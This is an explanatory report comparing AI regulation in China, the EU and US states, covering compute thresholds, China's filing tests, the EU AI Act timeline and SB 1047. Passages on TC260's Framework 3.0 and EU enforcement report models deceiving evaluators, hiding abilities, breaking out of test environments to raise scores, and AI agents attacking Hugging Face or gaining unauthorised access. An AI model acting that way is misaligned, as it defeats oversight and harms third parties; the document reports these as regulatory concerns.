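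SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, guarded against covering too few models in one version and too many in another. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares the two. The May draft also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, so efficient models would have been included. The final bill dropped that test and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which would have excluded cheap ones.

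Governments can update their thresholds. The European Commission has the power to amend its threshold, and California's Department of Technology must assess the state's definition by 1 January 2027. But a US federal agency can take several months to several years to change a rule. At Ho's central estimate, a figure that was right when the agency began would be ten times too high a year later. US export controls on supercomputers had the same problem in the 1990s. Officials repeatedly raised the speed that defined a supercomputer as ordinary machines caught up with it, and eventually the unit they used to measure speed became obsolete.

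### Testing for ability, or letting a regulator decide

Instead of using a proxy such as training compute, a law could cover any model that tests show to have dangerous abilities. It would then cover even models trained efficiently with little compute. But a model can't be tested until it exists, so a capability trigger cannot protect the weights during training. It also gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if finding a dangerous property triggers the law, companies will investigate and disclose less, at a time when the public depends on them for most of what it knows about these risks.

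Pretraining loss has recently attracted interest as a compromise because developers can forecast it and it reflects better data and algorithms, which a count of operations misses. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. Jared Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic expects a limit on loss to push laboratories towards that kind of training, which has safety problems of its own. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, so the company would have reached a limit based on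 the earlier trend years sooner than expected. OpenAI also measured its loss on its own code, whereas a common limit would need a shared text that no developer had trained on.

A rule can also let a regulator name the models it covers. The European Commission can designate a model below the 10²⁵ compute threshold after considering its size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. This could catch a distilled model that falls below the threshold. The regulator has to know that the model exists, however, and user numbers are available only after release. Companies cannot plan around a decision the regulator has not yet made, and they have strong reasons to lobby over it or challenge it in court. Such challenges became easier in the United States in 2024, when the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. LawAI advises Congress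 to give an agency explicit power to define the covered models.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Under some laws, a developer's duties depend on its finances. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is easy to audit but is a poor measure of what a model can do. A well-funded laboratory may train a very strong model before it has sold anything. A company might also avoid the threshold by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with few sales, unless the law counts the whole group's revenue.

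Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to base coverage on research spending. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies with banks, whose products change quickly and can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly run. Drugs, by contrast, can sensibly be regulated one at a time because a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory.

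The stronger part of the case for regulating companies rather than models concerns risks that aren't tied to any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer might combine a powerful agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge with a weaker model that has it. A law that covers the company can address all of these risks, and it can apply before the company decides what to train next.

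A $1 billion spending threshold could miss a developer that achieves a lot with little money. DeepSeek's 2.788 million hours of processor time for V3 would cost about $5 million at the $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assume for a comparable chip. That excludes salaries, experiments and other research spending, but it shows how far below $1 billion the cost of one training run can be. A larger company might stay under the threshold by booking its spending under another heading or moving it to a partner. It could also dispute whether its research has the "express or foreseeable aim" of matching human cognition, as the sample text requires. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers may want a different figure, and they suggest a hybrid in which one model above a threshold brings the whole company under the law.

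### Rules on use and the meaning of "high-risk"

A rule on use does not need this kind of forecast. A bank knows when it starts using software to score loan applicants. The applicants' interest in a fair decision does not depend on how much compute went into the software, since a small model can score applicants just as unfairly as a large one.

When a rule covers uses of AI instead of models, the difficulty is deciding which uses matter. Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, defined a high-risk system as one that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" in areas such as employment, lending, housing and healthcare. Texas legislators considered a broader bill, HB 1709, until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users, and its definition of a decision included the smaller choices that lead to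 a final one. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because the platform's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. Drafting the job description with a chatbot might also have required one.

A court might have rejected that reading of the bill, but an employer would have had to take the risk or do the paperwork. A narrower definition can exclude too much. If the law covers only systems that make the final decision, a lender can have an employee approve every score and say that the software merely advised. Under Colorado's "substantial factor" wording, the employee's approval alone doesn't exempt the lender, but somebody still has to judge how much the employee relied on the score.

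## China: rules that begin when a service opens to the public

China's main rules on generative AI apply once the public in mainland China can use a service. They use neither a compute threshold nor a list of high-risk decisions. The central text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI, issued the Measures jointly with six other government bodies. They are binding and took effect on 15 August 2023.

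### Who has to comply

Under Article 2, the Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, pictures, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A company can therefore train a model of any size, test it and let its own staff write code with it without any duties under the Measures. A service for users abroad is also exempt. Laws on personal information and cybersecurity still apply in these cases.

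The duties apply to the "provider", meaning any organisation or person that offers such a service, including through a programming interface that other businesses connect to. A developer that runs its own chatbot is a provider, and so is a shop whose public assistant runs on somebody else's model. Foreign companies are also providers if they serve people in China. When their services break the rules, Article 20 requires the CAC to have other agencies take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking access.

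The definition does not mention open weights. A company that only posts a model's weights for download does not run a service that generates content, so it is unclear whether the Measures apply to it. They clearly apply to a business that uses those weights to run a public chatbot in China.

### One chatbot's route to launch

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained its own model and wants to open a chatbot to everyone in China. Article 17 requires services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", roughly those that can shape opinion or bring people together to act, to undergo a security assessment and complete a filing. A chatbot that will discuss any subject clearly qualifies. The April 2023 draft would have required an assessment of every public generative service, according to the Library of Congress' *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023). The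 final article sets no deadline, but regulators expect companies to complete the filing before they launch.

The company first assesses itself or pays an outside agency to do it. The method comes from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document usually called TC260-003 after the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), is national standard GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps most of the earlier figures. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it.

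The "T" in the number marks a recommended standard, which is not itself law. The tests have practical force through filing, because TC260-003 instructs companies to assess themselves by its method and submit the report when they file.

To run the tests, the company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. These are the main checks in the 2025 standard:

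| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each medium, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data for each medium | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the 31 risks |
| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the 31 risks |
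| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The pass mark for answers applies to the model's output before any filtering, so a company can't rely on blocking bad answers afterwards. The last check prevents companies from passing with a chatbot that refuses to talk about China at all. The model may decline no more than 15 of its 300 questions, which cover subjects such as the country's political system, history and ethnic groups.

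The report gives a separate result for each provision of the requirements. Under TC260-003, a company that falls short can still submit its report if it explains why. It may also show that another measure works equally well or describe how it plans to comply. The company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal assessments sign any report prepared in-house. A report may conclude that the company meets only some of the requirements, and TC260-003 leaves the consequences to the regulator.

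The company applies to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews the application before the national office does. The CAC publishes lists of the services that have completed filing. A business that only connects its product to a filed model can usually use a shorter process at the provincial office, called registration. TC260-003 tells businesses that build on another company's foundation model to choose one that its developer has filed. A developer that wants Chinese businesses to use its model in public products therefore has a reason to file, even if it has no chatbot of its own.

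The duties continue after launch. When the provider finds illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop the output, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities. The 2025 standard calls for another in-house assessment after each important update.

Under Article 21, officials punish violations using the penalties in existing laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. If those laws provide no penalty, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or set a deadline for corrections. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The draft also included a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, but the Library of Congress notes that the final version dropped it. A suspension order takes the chatbot away from the public, but the Measures would not stop the company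 from continuing to train the model.

### How a rule triggered at launch governs training

The Measures apply only to companies that serve the public, but several of their duties cover work done long before a service opens. Article 7 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's text requires providers to train on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and take effective measures to make the training data more accurate and diverse. Article 8 requires clear rules for the workers who label data during development, training for those workers, and spot checks of their work. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from, how much there was and how workers labelled it.

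The 2025 standard sets out a procedure for meeting these duties. Before the Hangzhou company collects data from a website or other source, it checks a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that Chinese internet rules define, the company may not collect from that source. It samples the data again after collection and applies the same limit. It then filters everything that remains, and the finished training data must pass the checks in the table.

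These steps are hard to do retroactively. An assessor examines at least a tenth of the records that the company made before collecting any data, and a company that began keeping records only when it applied to file would not have these. If the finished data failed, the company might have to retrain the model. A developer planning a public launch in China therefore has good reason to follow the standard from the start of data collection, although officials cannot enforce the Measures against it until it offers a service.

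The standard also sets some security requirements for development. Companies must audit their development software for vulnerabilities and check the model for backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour). They must also separate the computers used for training from those that answer the public, which makes it harder for an intruder to get from the public service to the training system. But the standard has no specific rule on the theft of weights, and a company that never plans to launch has no reason to file a report under it.

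### What the tests look for

The 31 types of risk fall into five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image, promoting separatism and spreading harmful falsehoods. Terrorism, violence and pornography are in the same group. Nine concern discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine.

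The question bank needs at least 50 questions for each type in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. That makes a minimum of 400 questions on core values, 450 on discrimination and 280 on everything else. The company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes.

By this count alone, discrimination gets slightly more attention than politics. The political emphasis is clearer in the company's screening list of at least 10,000 keywords, which must include 200 terms for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Many of the questions that a model must not refuse are also about China's political system and history, so the company has to train it to answer them acceptably. This matches the government's wider priorities. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the minister of state security, in a September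 2026 essay, listed a threat to the political regime among AI's six principal risks.

The tests have much less to do with weapons, hacking or loss of control. Under the general provisions of TC260's 2024 document, providers should be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. The provisions also mention malware and biological and chemical weapons. But the document sets no questions, sample sizes or pass marks for these dangers, and the requirements and risk list of the 2025 standard omit the warning. A company could include questions about making a bomb under terrorism or "other content prohibited by laws", but it could also meet every minimum without asking any.

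Adding such questions would not be enough, because the 90 per cent pass mark was designed for offensive or unlawful content, where one bad answer usually does limited harm. If a model gave usable instructions for a nerve agent in one answer out of ten, an attacker could get them by asking repeatedly. The tests also cover only the content of a model's answers, so a model could answer all 1,000 questions acceptably and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. They do not cover what a model does as an agent with access to software tools.

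Some Chinese institutions have tested for these dangers separately. A major state-affiliated think tank evaluated coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Issue 24 of AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. The same think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low governance priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term.

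Companies can also take precautions that the filing tests do not require. In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed the open release of GLM-5.3, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and gave safety as the reason. A Concordia researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety for such a delay. By late October, the weights were public and two ministries were proposing export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

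### Rules that start earlier

China also has a binding rule that applies during development, under a separate set of measures. On 2 April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued final rules on ethics review of AI research. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) explains that universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review projects before they proceed. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version removed that phrase.

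The rules apply to research projects, so they can cover a model that never reaches the public. They fill part of the gap left by Article 2, though it is too early to say how much. A committee inside a company may be reluctant to stop a project that managers want. The company can send the review to an outside service centre instead, but the same centre cannot do both reviews of a project. Two state-linked institutes plan standards on how to assess ethical risks and what skills reviewers need. Those standards will largely determine whether a committee asks about hacking and weapons or mainly about privacy and fairness.

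According to *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), the government is also turning its general principle of human control into concrete rules for AI agents. The rules leave decisions about an agent's actions to the user. They date from May 2026 and focus more on agents already in use than on models still in training. By then, TC260 had published a non-binding 90-page report identifying 11 threats from agents, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of software tools. The report proposed eight new standards, six of them to be prioritised over the next one or two years.

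TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, deals more directly with dangers inside a laboratory than any other official Chinese text so far. It warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and that people may become unable to predict or control the pace and direction of its progress. The risks it lists include the theft of model weights, as well as models that deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or acquire access without permission. One passage describes models that exploited faults in a test environment, broke out of it and intruded into real systems to improve their scores. The framework names no company, but the description resembles the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026.

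The framework has separate guidance for people who develop models, build applications, operate them and use them. The factors it lists for grading risks are the setting in which people use a system, how intelligent the system is and how widely people use it. Training compute is not one of them, so a model trained with little compute could still receive a high risk grade.

None of this is mandatory. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls the framework a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise companies. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace similarly thought version 2.0 could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. The filing tests developed in much the same way, starting as a technical document in February 2024 and becoming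 a national standard in April 2025. The standard omitted the earlier warning about weapons and self-replication, so later rules may also omit some of the new framework's concerns.

### Prospects for a general AI law

So far, the government has preferred to add AI provisions to existing laws. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI, but *AI Safety in China* concludes that the clause creates no new binding obligations for developers. New rules for particular kinds of service have been stricter. Since 15 July 2026, for example, a binding regulation on AI companions has prohibited companies from offering virtual partners to minors. It too regulates services that people use, not model training in general.

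Three groups of legal scholars have drafted general AI laws, but none of the drafts has legal force. The most recent, released by scholars at Nanjing University in April 2026, is 13 pages long, while the other two are about 30 pages each. It sets out separate duties for developers, providers, deployers and users, bans some uses and leaves most details to later regulations. Writers in state media argued the same month that it was too early for a unified law and that such a law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology.

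The national plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for managing risk over the full life cycle of AI, including monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It also promises stronger algorithm registration and security assessments. These policy goals set priorities for officials but do not legally bind companies. The plan's only specific examples of risk are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China. In the spring, the newsletter reported no sign of an imminent comprehensive law, since the legislature had promised only more research on AI legislation.

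The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, went slightly further than the legislature in its work report that spring. According to AI Safety in China, the commission called for progress on AI legislation and faster work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks. That report does not bind companies either. Chinese policy has alternated between control and growth since 2017, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), so work on such plans may speed up or slow down.

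The effect of any resulting standards will depend on whether they are mandatory and when they apply. Recommended standards that companies meet when they file could add tests for hacking or weapons, but would still leave out a company that never offers its model to the public. Covering that company would take a mandatory standard or a law that applies from training onwards.

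## European Union: rules that begin at the market and reach back to training

The EU's AI Act, like China's rules on generative services, applies once a company offers its product to others. But it requires companies with the most capable models to address the risks of weapons, hacking and loss of control, which China's filing tests mostly leave out, and to do much of that work before launch. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties take effect on different dates, some of which the EU changed in July 2026.

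The AI Act usually applies when a company places an AI system or model "on the market", meaning that it first makes it available in the EU. The Act binds providers (roughly, developers), importers, distributors and deployers, which use AI in their work. Its duties range from data collection to reporting incidents after launch. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine providers of general-purpose models and take their models off the market, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on particular uses.

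### Rules on uses and rules on models

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a law about uses. The part of the Act that covers uses bans a few practices outright, such as manipulating people in harmful ways or scoring them unfairly. It also requires chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine, and publishers of deepfakes to label them.

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. One group covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, lending and border control. The other covers AI systems that serve as safety components in products regulated by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. The developer of a credit-scoring system, for example, must manage its risks, check the training data for bias, keep logs and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Before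 selling the system, the developer must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements. For most Annex III uses, developers do this check themselves. A bank that buys the system has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning a competent person to supervise it.

Lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models after the first draft, as generative AI spread, according to Smuha's introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the text. Because the law sorted systems by purpose, it had no obvious place for a model with thousands of purposes.

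The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, according to *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, PubAffairs Bruxelles' repost of an August 2025 Commission notice. Every provider of such a model has duties on documentation and copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, have extra duties on safety and security. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers these extra duties address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

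### When a model counts as on the market

Under Article 2, the AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The current wording is in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the latest changes marked by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A company makes a model available when it supplies it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even for free. Both access through a programming interface and a download of the weights count. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, adds that a company also places its model on the market when it offers its own product with the model built in, so a developer that sells only a chatbot still has to meet the duties on models.

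Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, explains that the definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before release to the market.

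These exemptions are hard to reconcile with Article 55, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. One way to do so is to read the duty as starting when the model reaches the market but also covering how the company developed it. A company that launches in the EU would then have to show that it had dealt with the risks of training, but the Commission could not act against it before release. A stricter reading would apply the duty as soon as a company starts training a model that it intends to sell in Europe. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers models that a company only uses internally.

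### One model's duties in time order

Suppose a company in Boston plans to train a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, starting in January, and to offer it to customers in Europe and America in October.

Under Article 52, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model's training compute passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The company can estimate the total from its plans, so the two weeks could begin before training does. Notification is the only duty with a fixed deadline that can fall months before launch, although the company could argue that the research exemption lets it wait. The company can start training without the Commission's permission or a reply.

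The company needs a copyright policy while it collects data. Its web crawlers, for example, must respect machine-readable notices in which website owners reserve their rights. If the crawlers ignored those notices, adopting a policy later would not correct the training data.

By October the company must have technical documents that describe the model's design, training process, data sources, computing power and energy use. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask to see the documents. Businesses that build on the model get a separate set explaining what the model can and cannot do. The company also publishes a summary of its training content, using the Commission's template, and appoints a representative in the EU.

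Because the model is above the compute threshold, the company must also evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. The recitals call for these evaluations particularly before the first launch. The company must reduce the systemic risks it finds and protect the model and the computers that hold it. After launch, it must report serious incidents "without undue delay".

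| Duty | When the company must act | Work before release that the duty concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that the model will | Planning and pre-training |
| Copyright policy | By launch | Data collection |
| Technical documents | By launch, with updates afterwards | Design, data, training and testing |
| Public summary of training content | At launch | Data collection and further training |
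| Evaluation | Particularly before first launch, then as needed | Testing |
| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | Throughout the model's life | Development as a whole |
| Security | Throughout the model's life | Protection of weights from pre-training onwards |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Disputed for incidents during testing |

Almost every duty concerns work the company does before October. But if the company decides in September to launch only in America, it no longer has to publish the summary or complete the technical documents, and the Commission would find it hard to punish the company for having had poor security in the spring. As in China, a planned launch gives the developer good reason to comply early, but the Commission has no clear right to check during training.

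A company that releases its model's weights openly still has these duties. The Act exempts free, open-source models from some of the documentation rules, but only if they pose no systemic risk.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough or what counts as adequate security. The Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to fill in such details. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is meant only for providers of systemic-risk models and contains most of the duties that apply during development.

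Signatories to that chapter commit to writing a safety framework that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must have it ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launch. If the Boston company notified the Commission in early January, its framework would be due in early February, while the model was still in training.

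The framework must also specify when the company will run quick tests, for instance after a certain amount of training or before more staff get access. A fuller assessment follows before launch, normally with independent outside evaluators. The company defines tiers of risk in advance and explains which it considers acceptable. If the risk is too high, the company should not proceed with development, release or use until it has reduced the risk. This is the closest the EU's rules come to halting a training run, but the company itself sets the limit and decides whether the model has exceeded it.

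A company must protect a model's weights from outside criminals and insiders until it publishes or deletes them. The chapter also suggests isolated computing environments to stop a model from copying itself elsewhere. Models are exempt if they are less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since stealing them would gain a thief little.

By launch, the signatory must send the AI Office a report on the model's risks, its test results and the reasons for considering release acceptable. The full report can be up to 15 working days late if the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith and the signatory provides an interim version on time. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some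 other harms. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, while Meta refused, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. Under *Article 55*, a signatory may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until an official European standard exists. A company that neither signs nor follows such a standard must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission had told non-signatories to expect more scrutiny. The Commission must also consider commitments made under the Code when it sets a fine.

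The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of conformity. A signatory that follows the Code may therefore still have to defend itself against a finding that it broke the Act.

### What the Commission can do, and has done

The duties on models began on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market on that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion,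 that would be €600 million.

The Commission can also remove a model from the market. In September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Such an order would apply only in the EU and could not retrieve open weights that people had already downloaded. The Act does not expressly give the Commission power to stop a training run.

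So far, the reported uses of these powers are requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how laboratories prevent people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor models after release. The questions about theft and outside evaluation concern what happens inside a laboratory, often before launch.

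More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Many developers had published only a sketchy summary of their training data, or none. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company can be fined if it doesn't answer that one.

In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because an OpenAI agent had attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen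 did not name the companies, but said the requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

Constantin also reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach, because the research exemption appears to exclude testing. The requests alone will not settle this, because a company may answer questions about its test environment without conceding that the Act covers it. The dispute would probably reach a court only if the Commission imposed a fine or ordered changes.

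The AI Office is small for the job. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, with 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, according to Soares. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. The research group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The regulation and safety teams together have fewer than half that many. Enforcement may also strain relations with the United States, since the main providers are American. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

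### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Most of the duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In July the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. These are the dates before and after the change:

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
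|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers over model providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Notices for chatbots and labels on deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market by 2 August; otherwise unchanged |
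| Bans on AI systems for sexual images without consent and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk safety components in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Act began as a law about uses, but the postponement means that its rules for some uses will apply later than its rules for model developers. The Commission can already question a developer about how it protects its model's weights, while the Act's main duties on software that ranks job applicants are still a year away. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, continue to apply to that software.

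Some systems will escape the high-risk rules for longer. A system already on the market when the rules start comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union's amending regulation extends this exemption to further copies of the same type and model. A company that sells its first credit-scoring system in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years without the new assessment. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

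The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

The Omnibus strengthened enforcement in one respect. It gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. The Office can inspect the provider's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover to make the provider cooperate. The articles on models contain no such right of inspection. Officials may enter a company's Paris office to examine how its chatbot complies with the Act, but to examine how the underlying model was trained, they must rely on documents, interviews and access to the model itself.

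## United States: state laws on the companies that train the largest models

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply as soon as a company starts training a large enough model, even if it never offers the model to anyone. China's rules on generative services do not apply that early, and lawyers dispute whether the EU's do. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect in January 2027. All three require much less than SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

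### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set conditions that a developer had to meet before it began training a model. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, along with some expensive fine-tuned versions of them. The developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers, and write a safety protocol that explained how it would test the model and when it would shut the model down.

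The developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control. This did not include copies of open weights on other people's computers. Cloud companies that rented out enough computing power to train such a model had to check who their customers were and be able to shut down the machines those customers rented.

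Before releasing the model or using it internally for anything except training and testing, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the bill prohibited both internal use and release. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

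California's attorney general could have sued over violations and asked a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The bill did not expressly allow any official to halt training, but a court might have ordered a halt, and the developer would have been able to comply at once.

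### The objections and the veto

OpenAI and many people in Silicon Valley opposed the bill, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). The shutdown requirement was one of its most controversial parts. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that it went well beyond anything considered during negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The legal standard for developers was also uncertain, since a court might decide years later whether a model's risk had been "unreasonable".

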